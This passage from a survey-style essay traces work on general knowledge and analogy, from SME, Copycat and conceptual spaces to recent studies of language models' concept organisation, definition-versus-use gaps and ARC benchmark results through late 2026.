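A group's score is the sum of the weights of its matches.

The inference about temperature is correct, and nobody had put it in the heat description. But SME cannot check such inferences, which Falkenhainer and colleagues call surmises, so another program or a person has to.

SME contains no facts about water, heat or any other subject, so it is a general method in the same sense as the plumber's trick of halving the pipework. By 1989 its builders had run it on more than 40 examples. It works best on descriptions with long chains of causes. If the descriptions are unconnected facts that all use the same predicate, the number of possible groups can grow as fast as the factorial of the number of facts, which is about 3.6 million for ten facts.

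The user also has to choose which two situations SME compares. Gick and Holyoak's participants had similar help once they were told to use the fortress story, and most people found applying the story easier than noticing that it was relevant.

### Copycat

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter started work on the program Copycat in 1983 and developed it with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Copycat solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Almost everyone answers ijl, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Other possible answers are ijd, which changes the last letter to d, and ijk, which stays the same because it contains no c.

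Other puzzles make it less clear what counts as doing the same thing. In *The Copycat Project*, Hofstadter and Mitchell ask what happens to ijkk if aabc changes to aabd. Replacing the last letter with its successor gives ijkl. Most people find this crude and prefer ijll, treating the two k's as a unit. Hofstadter and Mitchell say that the concept "letter" has slipped into "group of letters". They designed Copycat to make such slippages only when there is a reason to.

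Copycat's long-term knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts, including the 26 letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Links join related concepts. A shorter link makes it easier for one concept to replace the other, and the lengths change during a run. When the program finds an instance of a concept, that concept becomes more active and passes some of its activity to its neighbours.

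Copycat does all its processing with small pieces of code called codelets, and no part of the program directs the rest. One codelet might detect that b follows a, and another might check whether that link fits with the existing links. Copycat picks the next codelet at random, but more urgent ones have a better chance of being picked.

A number called the temperature controls how random the choices are. It is high when the program has built little structure and falls as the parts of that structure start to fit together. If one letter is twice as noticeable as another, a codelet is about twice as likely to choose it at a medium temperature. At a high temperature the codelet is nearly as likely to choose either letter, and at a low one it nearly always chooses the more noticeable letter.

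A run on ijk goes roughly like this:

1. At first, Copycat has only the letters, which ones are next to each other and which are at the ends. The temperature is 100. Codelets look around and find a few links, such as b following a.
2. These links activate the concept "successor", which adds codelets that look for more successors. Copycat soon represents abc and ijk as groups that run forwards through the alphabet.
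3. Other codelets pair a with i, b with j and c with k, because they are in the same positions. Another describes the change from abc to abd as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor".
4. Everything fits together, so the temperature falls and the structures become hard to dislodge. No concept has to slip, and applying the rule to ijk gives ijl.

The same approach fails on xyz because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Copycat's alphabet does not go round in a circle. Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, trace a run in which the program got past this problem:

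1. The run starts like the one on ijk. The temperature falls to 76, then 71, then almost to zero. Copycat then tries to replace z by its successor and can't.
2. The temperature jumps back to 100, so existing structures break easily. Since z caused the failure, the concept "z" becomes very active. Its activity spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet".
3. A codelet proposes pairing the a in abc with the z in xyz. For this, "first" has to slip into "last", and "leftmost" into "rightmost".
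4. With a and z paired, Copycat begins to represent xyz as a group that runs backwards from z, and the temperature falls to 60. "Successor" then slips into "predecessor". The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

Copycat changed its representation of xyz during this run, whereas SME can't change the descriptions of water and heat. Copycat rarely did this. In most runs on this puzzle, it either never paired a with z or soon broke up the pair. Its more common answers were xyd, xyz and yyz.

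Hofstadter and Mitchell meant the letters to stand for other subjects. "Successor" could represent any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a run of letters could represent a family or a workplace. The design may allow this, but to use Copycat on real families, somebody would have to write a new network of concepts about families. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) acknowledges that people built the network by hand, that the program can't learn new concepts, and that its settings were complicated and somewhat ad hoc. Like SME, Copycat also has to be told which situations to compare.

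Other researchers have used similar designs for music and image recognition. Copycat's direct successor, Metacat, still works in what the *Metacat Home Page* calls "an idealized world of analogy problems". Copycat is unusually flexible for a domain-restricted system, but it works in a very small domain.

### The dispute over hand-made representations

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that programs like SME start work after a person has already done the hard part, which is choosing how to describe the situations. In the water example, whoever wrote the descriptions used the word "flow" for both water and heat, and listed the source, destination, substance and path for each. Seeing heat as something that flows from one place to another is most of the insight. If the writer had put "the coffee warms the ice cube" instead,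 SME would have had no second "flow" to match. The writer also left out irrelevant details, such as the colour of the beaker and the price of the coffee.

Chalmers and colleagues made the same complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. BACON started with a table of exactly those two quantities, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare.

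They also rejected the idea that a separate module could write the descriptions before the comparison begins, because what belongs in a description depends on the comparison. To see that DNA is like a zipper, a person has to think of two strands that separate, but to see that it is like a computer program, they have to think of a sequence of instructions. A description written in advance could cover both only by including nearly everything about DNA, and the program would then have to find the relevant parts.

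Mitchell's more recent example is Joe Biden's description of himself as a bridge to a future generation of leaders, which people easily connect with the Golden Gate Bridge. SME can't pair the two if a programmer writes the Golden Gate Bridge as a relation between three things (the bridge, San Francisco and Marin County) and Biden's bridge as a relation between two (Biden and the future generation). Falkenhainer and colleagues also note that SME treats "Block A is red" and "the colour of block A is red" differently, although the two statements are logically equivalent.

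Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that mapping is general because it is separate from building descriptions. Their mapping program, SME, can work on physics, stories or pictures, using descriptions from other programs. The programs can also take turns, with one revising a description after SME has made a first comparison. They thought Copycat was more limited because people had hand-made the materials from which it builds its representations, and had designed them for strings of letters. Copycat also builds and compares representations in a single process, so nobody can take out the part that makes analogies and apply it to another subject, such as heat.

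SME's best results on material that nobody had described by hand come from intelligence tests. A Raven's matrix is a grid of shapes with one missing, and the person taking the test chooses the shape that completes the pattern. Andrew Lovett and colleagues combined SME with CogSketch, a program that turns drawings into logical descriptions. SME compares neighbouring shapes to find what changes along each row, then compares those changes. Mitchell reports that the combined system solved 56 of the 60 problems in the standard test.

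This result only partly answers the critics. Nobody wrote a description of each problem, but people had divided the drawings into separate objects, and programmers had chosen the properties and relations that CogSketch detects, such as size, rotation and one shape being inside another. Making these choices once for the whole test is much better than making them for every problem, but the resulting system can describe shapes and not abstract events such as a bankruptcy.

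Chalmers and colleagues were right about where most of the difficulty is, but their program, Copycat, did not overcome it, because it builds new descriptions out of 60 concepts that people chose for it. Forbus and colleagues have better evidence on the narrower question of whether mapping can be a separate, reusable process, because SME has worked on a wide range of subjects. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) argue that SME's main principles, such as matching each item to only one other, hold for human comparisons ranging from visual perception to changes in scientific concepts.

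### Concepts as regions in a space

SME and Copycat both represent concepts as named symbols. In his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors instead represents a concept as a region of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size, weight or sweetness. Each object is a point in the space, and similar objects are close together. He proposed that the regions for natural concepts are convex, which means that anything between two members of a concept is also a member.

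One way to get such regions is to give each concept a prototype and assign every object to the nearest one. Suppose the dimensions are width and height in centimetres. A typical cup is 8 wide and 9 high, and a typical bowl is 15 wide and 6 high. The distance between an object and a prototype is

*d* = √(*w*₁ × (difference in width)² + *w*₂ × (difference in height)²),

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights for how much each dimension matters. For a new vessel that is 12 wide and 9 high, the distances are:

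| Weights | Distance to the cup | Distance to the bowl | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1, height 1 | √(16 + 0) = 4.00 | √(9 + 9) = 4.24 | Cup |
| Width 1, height 0.25 | √(16 + 0) = 4.00 | √(9 + 2.25) = 3.35 | Bowl |

The vessel and the prototypes are the same in both rows, but making height less important moves the boundary, so the vessel is classified as a bowl instead of a cup. People also move this boundary depending on context. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people were more likely to call a vessel a bowl if they imagined it full of mashed potato. A conceptual space can account for this just by changing the weights, whereas a rule that defined cups by their exact proportions would need an exception for vessels containing mashed potato.

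Somebody still has to choose the dimensions, or a program has to learn them. This is easy for vessels and colours, but it isn't clear what the dimensions of an alibi would be. Relations are also hard to represent, since the statement that a pressure difference causes a flow isn't naturally a point in a space. Gärdenfors placed spaces at a level between symbols and neural networks, and did not expect them to replace symbols. The geometry works for any subject, but a program that uses it can only classify things along the dimensions it has.

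### Too little knowledge, and all of one kind

Cognitive architectures are attempts to build a single design for memory, learning and reasoning that can work on any task. Examples include ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human performance, and Newell's Soar. In 2018 Antonio Lieto, Christian Lebiere and Alessandro Oltramari argued that the knowledge in these systems has two problems, which they called size and homogeneity.

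Each model usually contains only the knowledge needed for the task its builders are studying, so its store of knowledge is small. A model of how people do subtraction, for example, has facts about numbers but not about kitchens. The architecture may be general, but its builders don't learn how it would pick the relevant facts from a store as large as a person's. Cyc, with its millions of statements, had the opposite problem.

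The homogeneity problem is that a system tends to store all its knowledge about a concept in one form, while people seem to use several. A person who sees a whale for the first time will probably think it is a fish, because it looks like one. The same person can learn that whales are mammals and infer that they have to come up for air, even though whales still look like fish. A program that stores only typical features will make mistakes about how whales breathe. If it stores only definitions, it can't explain why people confuse whales with fish.

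Lieto and colleagues built a system called DUAL-PECCS to address the homogeneity problem. It stores typical features and remembered examples in conceptual spaces, and strict facts in an ontology taken from Cyc. It looks for the most similar concept, then checks that answer against the ontology. This is a sensible way to combine two kinds of knowledge, although people still have to supply both.

### A ranking of analogy programs in 2026

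Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, compare older analogy programs with language models. They use the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Lieto introduced in 2021 to measure how closely a program's workings resemble human thought, rather than just how good its answers are. The ranking includes SME, CogSketch, language models and METCL, a program that makes metaphors by adding typical properties of one concept to another. Given a job and a jail, such a program might produce a job that restricts people's freedom.

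The grid's generality score covers five areas of ability. Four are mental: numbers, reasoning, vision and language. The fifth is sensing and moving. A system gets 1 for covering an area, 0.5 for covering part of it and 0 otherwise. The average of the four mental areas counts for half the score, and sensing and moving count for the other half. CogSketch gets 0.5 for reasoning, 0.5 for vision and 0 for the rest, so its generality is

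0.5 × (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125.

Language models score 0.5 because they get full marks in all four mental areas but none for sensing and moving. Donvito and Lieto also give a version that weights the five areas equally, which raises language models to 0.8 and CogSketch to 0.2.

| System | Resemblance to theories of human analogy and metaphor | Generality | Match with human performance | Overall |
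|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSketch | 0.606 | 0.125 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| SME | 0.606 | 0.063 | 0.923 | 0.549 |
| METCL | 0.407 | 0.125 | 0.714 | 0.413 |
| Language models (average) | 0.109 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.324 |

The systems rank in this order largely because the first column counts for half of the overall score. That column records whether a system has each of six features taken from psychological theories. Four of the six come from Gentner's theory, and SME has all four because its builders wrote it to implement that theory. If the three columns count equally and generality is calculated from five equally weighted areas, language models score 0.496 and overtake METCL at 0.440, but they stay behind SME and CogSketch.

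The performance column is less reliable. SME and CogSketch share a score from a single test, an earlier run on Raven's matrices. They made four mistakes, all on problems among the six that people found hardest. The language models' score is an average over several tests, mostly of models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which were years out of date by 2026. At least one entry is also doubtful. Donvito and Lieto report that Llama, like people, did worse as the matrices became more complex, yet they mark its errors as not humanlike. Marking them as humanlike would raise Llama's score on that test from 0.44 to about 0.94, slightly above CogSketch's.

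The ranking is therefore much better evidence about which programs follow Gentner's theory than about which are most flexible. Its generality figures show how narrow the older programs are, whatever weights are chosen. But they measure how many areas a system covers, not whether it can apply an idea from one area to another. Four separate programs for numbers, reasoning, vision and language, connected by Feigenbaum's "big switch", would get the same 0.5 as a single system that could use what it knew about water to reason about heat.

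## Learning general knowledge from text

A language model forms its concepts during training, from text that people wrote for other purposes, whereas people chose the concepts in Cyc, SME and Copycat before those programs ran. A single language model can answer questions about tax law, grief and baking, so its knowledge is clearly broad. It is less clear whether its concepts are organised like human ones, or whether a model that applies a concept correctly in one question will do so in the next.

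### How prediction produces breadth

A language model has billions of weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns its input into a prediction. The weights start out random. A training program then repeats these steps on an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code:

1. It splits a passage into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, here a list of perhaps several thousand numbers.
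2. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a procedure called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector.
3. It uses the last vector to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The jar slipped off the shelf and", the network might give "smashed" a probability of 0.01.
4. It looks up the token that really came next and calculates a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave that token. If the token was "smashed", the penalty is 4.6. With a probability of 0.5, it would have been only 0.7.
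5. It adjusts the weights slightly to make the penalty smaller.

None of these steps is specific to jars. Learning any pattern that makes text more predictable reduces the penalty, whether the pattern concerns glass, bacteria or divorce, and the same weights are used for all of them. The breadth of the model's knowledge therefore comes from the text, and the training procedure is as general as GPS's means-ends analysis.

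Writers take it for granted that people can't eat while they are asleep, so Lenat's team wrote it down. A network can learn this from text that never states it, because in a great many stories people wake up before they have breakfast. It can even learn something like an ontology. Wikidata's editors chose its kinds of things and relations by hand, and *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* found that language models learn from raw text to organise concepts in very similar ways.

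Most well-known models of late 2026 learn from more than text prediction. Developers also train many of them on images, then on sample conversations, and then on problems whose answers a program can check. This last stage helps produce reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Text prediction therefore can't account for all of a current model's abilities.

### Concepts as directions and regions

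Words that appear in similar company get similar vectors. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. "Robin" scores higher with "sparrow" than with "spanner", and words for birds tend to occupy a region of their own.

Directions in the space can also represent meaning, because the difference between the male and female words is roughly the same for many pairs. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king", subtracted the one for "man" and added the one for "woman". Excluding those three words, the nearest word to the result was "queen". The space resembles Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, except that training sets its dimensions, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own.

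Mikolov's system gave each word one fixed vector, whereas the layers of a language model change a word's vector to suit the words before it. In Lenat and Feigenbaum's pair of sentences, the layers can shift the vector for "pen" towards writing tools after "the ink is in the" and towards enclosures after "the box is in the".

Finding a region for birds proves only that the information is there, and the network might not use it. Changing the vectors and observing the effect gives better evidence of use. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction in one of their models that became active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it. When they strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects and claimed to be the bridge.

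### Exceptions, context and relevance

To handle exceptions by circumscription, McCarthy had to write rules about abnormal birds. A language model has no such rules, and its prediction depends on everything in the prompt. A current model told that Tweety is a penguin will answer that he has feathers and doesn't fly. It will also give a sensible answer about a bird whose feet are set in concrete, although nobody entered that exception. However, circumscription specifies exactly which conclusions follow from a set of facts, while the only way to find out what a network will output is usually to run it, and rewording the prompt may change the answer.

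Handling context also takes less work. A model can distinguish Sherlock Holmes from Supreme Court Justice Holmes without a formula that assigns each statement to a context. Someone can add a bridge to the missionaries and cannibals puzzle by typing one more sentence, without rewriting a rule about boats. This kind of edit only works for facts in the prompt. A fact in the weights has no separate location that an editor could simply open and correct, so developers must train the model further, or users must supply the new fact each time.

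Attention compares each token with the ones before it, so nobody has to mark the relevant parts of a prompt in advance. The same calculation draws on facts stored in the weights, without searching through a list. This eases Fodor's difficulty for connections that somebody has written about, such as the one between tree rings and solar storms. Connections that nobody has made in print are harder. The fortress story can no longer test whether a model can make them, because psychology textbooks print it beside the radiation problem.

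Researchers once hoped to test for common sense with Winograd schemas, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In one of them, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get it removed. "It" refers to the tree, but if "removed" is changed to "repaired", "it" refers to the roof. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% of the original schemas right, and the test is now obsolete. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, in Science News, attributes this success to statistical clues in the schemas, since text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees. But knowing that people repair roofs and not trees is also common sense, so the schemas could not distinguish a model that had this knowledge from one that had only seen the words together.

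### Odd one out

A more detailed way to compare concepts is to ask which of three objects is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) used this task because the third object gives context for comparing the other two. For example, people may pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine.

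The method gives each object a score of zero or more on a number of dimensions. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the predicted probability that people will pair objects *i* and *j* rather than either with *k* is

e^*s*(*i*,*j*) / (e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + e^*s*(*i*,*k*) + e^*s*(*j*,*k*)).

Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink. A tomato scores 1 and 0, milk and wine both score 1 and 1, and a table scores 0 on both. The similarity of tomato and milk is 1 whatever the third object is, but the probability of pairing them depends on that object. It is e/(e + 1 + 1), or 58%, with the table and e/(e + e + e²), or 21%, with the wine.

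Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The human comparison data is just as large and, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), came from 12,340 participants.

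For each model, 66 dimensions were enough to give a stable map that predicted its choices. People could interpret many of the dimensions, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern" as examples. The maps also matched activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Xinhua (2025) reported that models trained on images as well as text matched people's choices more closely.

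Du and colleagues built these maps from the models' answers, so the maps describe behaviour and reveal little about the models' internal vectors. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used internal vectors from the model LLaMA3-70B to predict people's choices. The predictions were less accurate than the estimated ceiling of about 68%, which is set by how often people agree with each other and is low because many triplets have no obviously right answer. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

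Testing with only one task may also be misleading. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that the structure of GPT-3's concepts changed depending on whether the task was listing features, rating pairs or judging triplets, while people's stayed much the same. Du and colleagues' models are newer than GPT-3, but they too were years out of date by late 2026, and a good match on one task doesn't rule out that their conceptual structure also changes between tasks.

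### Typical birds and tidy categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies of the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, and compared people's judgements with vectors from more than 40 models. It included only models whose weights researchers could inspect, which excluded leading commercial models such as GPT-5.

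The researchers first used k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into compact groups, to group each model's vectors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size mattered little, and BERT-large, a much older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60. The categories formed early in training. In one model, OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps and improved only slowly after that.

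The models did much worse on typicality. If a model's vectors reflect that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, "robin" should be closer than "penguin" to "bird". The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the newer models that generate text. These figures come from the first layer, before the network has processed any context, but the correlations were even weaker at the layers that separated the categories best. A model might still give the right answer if asked which bird is more typical.

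Shani and colleagues then asked how efficiently people and models group things. They scored each set of categories by adding two terms. The first is complexity,

log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) Σ *n* log₂ *n*,

where *N* is the number of items and *n* is the size of each category. Eight animals in two groups of four have a complexity of 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and eight animals in eight groups have 3 bits. The second term is distortion, the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. A low total means few, compact groups.

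The models' groups scored lower than the human categories every time. Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress aggressively, while people keep untidier categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because k-means is designed to minimise distortion, which gives its groups a built-in advantage over categories that people developed for cooking, farming and conversation. The score also had no clear relation to how well models did on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The finding that the categories are present but typicality is faint is much better supported.

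Text may also contain less information about some parts of a concept than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words, with the same instructions as human raters. The table shows the number of comparisons in which a model's agreement with individual people was not detectably worse than people's agreement with each other.

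| Kind of rating | Example | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | How exciting or calming is this word? | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | How much do you experience a flower by smelling it? | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | How much do you experience a flower through actions of the torso? | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The two models trained on images as well as text, GPT-4 and Gemini, gave visual ratings closer to people's. These results are relevant to the naive physics that Patrick Hayes wanted to write down, because people learn much of what they know about liquids and heavy objects by handling them. But a model that rates the feel of a cup inaccurately may still predict correctly that it will spill.

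### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same is true of language models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered that it didn't.

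Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that required it to produce an example and 40% of those that required it to edit one. It also misclassified about 28% of examples. The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the figure so that 1 would mean guessing.

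*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that nobody gave the same tasks to people, and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. The objection about people is a good one, as the physics novice who filed momentum problems under "conservation of energy" illustrates. The post also halves all three failure rates, although the original paper had doubled only the classification rate.

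Mancoridis and colleagues make a stronger argument that doesn't depend on people being perfect. Exams work because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Somebody who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a teacher can catch this with a few questions. If a model's mistakes follow no such pattern, a good exam result is much weaker evidence of what it will do next.

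Researchers had models produce examples or non-examples of a concept, then judge their own answers in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, with rates of about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In a related test, Claude correctly answered that two people are third cousins if one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, but it disagreed with this answer when asked to mark it.

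All these models were old by late 2026. A more recent study, *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), reports a similar weakness. The models it tested could detect when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they were unreliable at assessing definitions that had the right context and rejected some correct ones.

### The ARC puzzles

Another problem with questions about haikus and game theory is that the training text is full of both. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is designed to measure how well a system can learn a new skill from very little experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such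 as objects, counting and simple geometry, so knowing many facts helps little.

Models that answer without writing out any reasoning did badly on ARC, and still did in early 2026. Reasoning models did much better, with an early version of OpenAI's o3 scoring 88% in late 2024. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether models reach their answers through the concepts the puzzles are about. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and asked models to state the rule as well as produce the answer grid.

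In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with each digit representing a colour. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits all the examples by coincidence, but it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

| | Puzzles answered correctly | Correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule |
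|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The models could run computer code in these tests, but o3 scored slightly higher without it, at 77.1%. The gap of 27% to 7% is large despite two weaknesses in the comparison with people. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no digits to sort by, and Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

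When the models received pictures instead of digits, the problem was reversed. With code, o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but gave the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. It often found the right rule but failed to apply it, partly because the models had trouble reading the size of the grid.

### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) applied the idea behind the haiku test to ARC. For each of 400 puzzles from the original set, it gave models five tasks, each in a separate conversation: write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. It tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with the amount of written reasoning set low.

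The models answered 63% to 89% of the puzzles correctly in the usual format but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that they couldn't have seen in training, they passed all five on 1% to 8%. The models' ranking also changed, as Kimi K2.5 scored lower than MiniMax M2.5 in the usual format (63% versus 73%) but passed all five tests almost twice as often.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, because a model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate this effect from real inconsistency, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took the five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when it took a single test five times. So most of these failures were ordinary unreliability, and changing the kind of question added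 only a little.

They also report that when a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, the program matched the wrong answer only 21% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will disagree with nearly every wrong answer, so the low figure was almost guaranteed. The models also were not shown their own programs when they took the other tests. The result does establish that the models made these errors even though they could state the rule.

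Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle has ten grids to solve instead of the usual few. They tested models with published weights, and the best, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles and all ten in 23%. If it had either found or missed the rule of each puzzle, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of puzzles and none in the rest. So in many puzzles, its approach worked for some grids but failed for others that follow the same rule.

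Its accuracy also varied by concept. It got 83% of grids right for puzzles about the centre of something, but 40% for putting things in order, 36% for "same and different" and 33% for counting.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded a vector inside the model at the point where it had read all the examples for a puzzle, then checked which puzzles had similar vectors. If two puzzles required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, their vectors were closer to each other than to the vector of a puzzle with a different operation 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For puzzles that shared a human concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. Matching the puzzles for appearance lowered the figure for operations only to 72%, so the grouping doesn't just reflect how the grids look.

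The model therefore groups puzzles that look different but work in the same way, somewhat as Chi's physicists did. But its groups correspond more closely to what the solver has to do than to the ideas people used to design the puzzles. Unlike Anthropic's researchers with the bridge, Mondorf and colleagues did not alter the vectors to see whether the answers changed, so the grouping may not be what produces the answers.

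### The scores of late 2026

The original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, has two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. These scores, all from 2026, are from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
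|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Earlier in the year, no model tested could play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model worked out the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the game worked.

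ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model succeeded by writing itself notes, in a shorthand it had made up, about where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, from a sample of about 500 members of the public.

The score depends heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the software kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, but 62.7% when only the notes the model selected were carried forward. The GPT-6 figure in the table evidently comes from the first setup, and the other near-perfect scores may too.

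These results show that language models can now handle some unfamiliar abstract problems. ARC Prize does not consider them proof of general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to the same action in the same way.

### Common sense or a patchwork

This evidence may mean that text has supplied the common sense that expert systems lacked, and that the remaining errors are lapses that better training will make rarer. It may instead mean that a language model is a very large collection of narrow skills, each tied to the kinds of question the model was trained on, and that people seldom notice the gaps because the model has so many skills.

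*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that complicated aims can emerge from a simple training objective, so saying that the models only predict words doesn't settle the matter. It also notes that, on some accounts, a machine understands if it behaves well enough and passes the tests. Anyone who accepts such an account still has to decide which tests to include, and the two readings lead to different predictions about those tests.

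If a model has a general concept of containment, it should do about equally well at defining, recognising and using the concept, whether the question uses digits or pictures. Its mistakes should be slips that a second attempt will often correct. If it has only patches of knowledge, its success should depend on the form of the question, and it should sometimes fail abruptly on a problem that seems to a person only slightly different from ones it can solve, much as MYCIN did with cholera.

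The models of 2025 looked much like a patchwork of separate skills. Without code tools, o3 solved 77% of the ConceptARC puzzles when they were presented as digits and 6% when they were presented as pictures. More recently, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first ARC test and under 3% on the third, though playing a game over many moves is quite different from solving a grid. Other evidence points towards more general knowledge. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on the five tests were of a kind that also occurs when the question is unchanged. The strongest models of late 2026 can also work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which they could not do with memorised answers alone.

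Scores rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 to 99.95% with GPT-6. A general ability to explore and plan may have become reliable enough to finish a game, or the developers may have added one very large patch by training on many similar games. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

People's general knowledge has gaps too. Leiser's interviewees held beliefs about colds that they had never compared with each other, and most of Gick and Holyoak's participants didn't apply a story they had just memorised. So gaps in a model's knowledge don't by themselves show that it lacks the kind of common sense people have.

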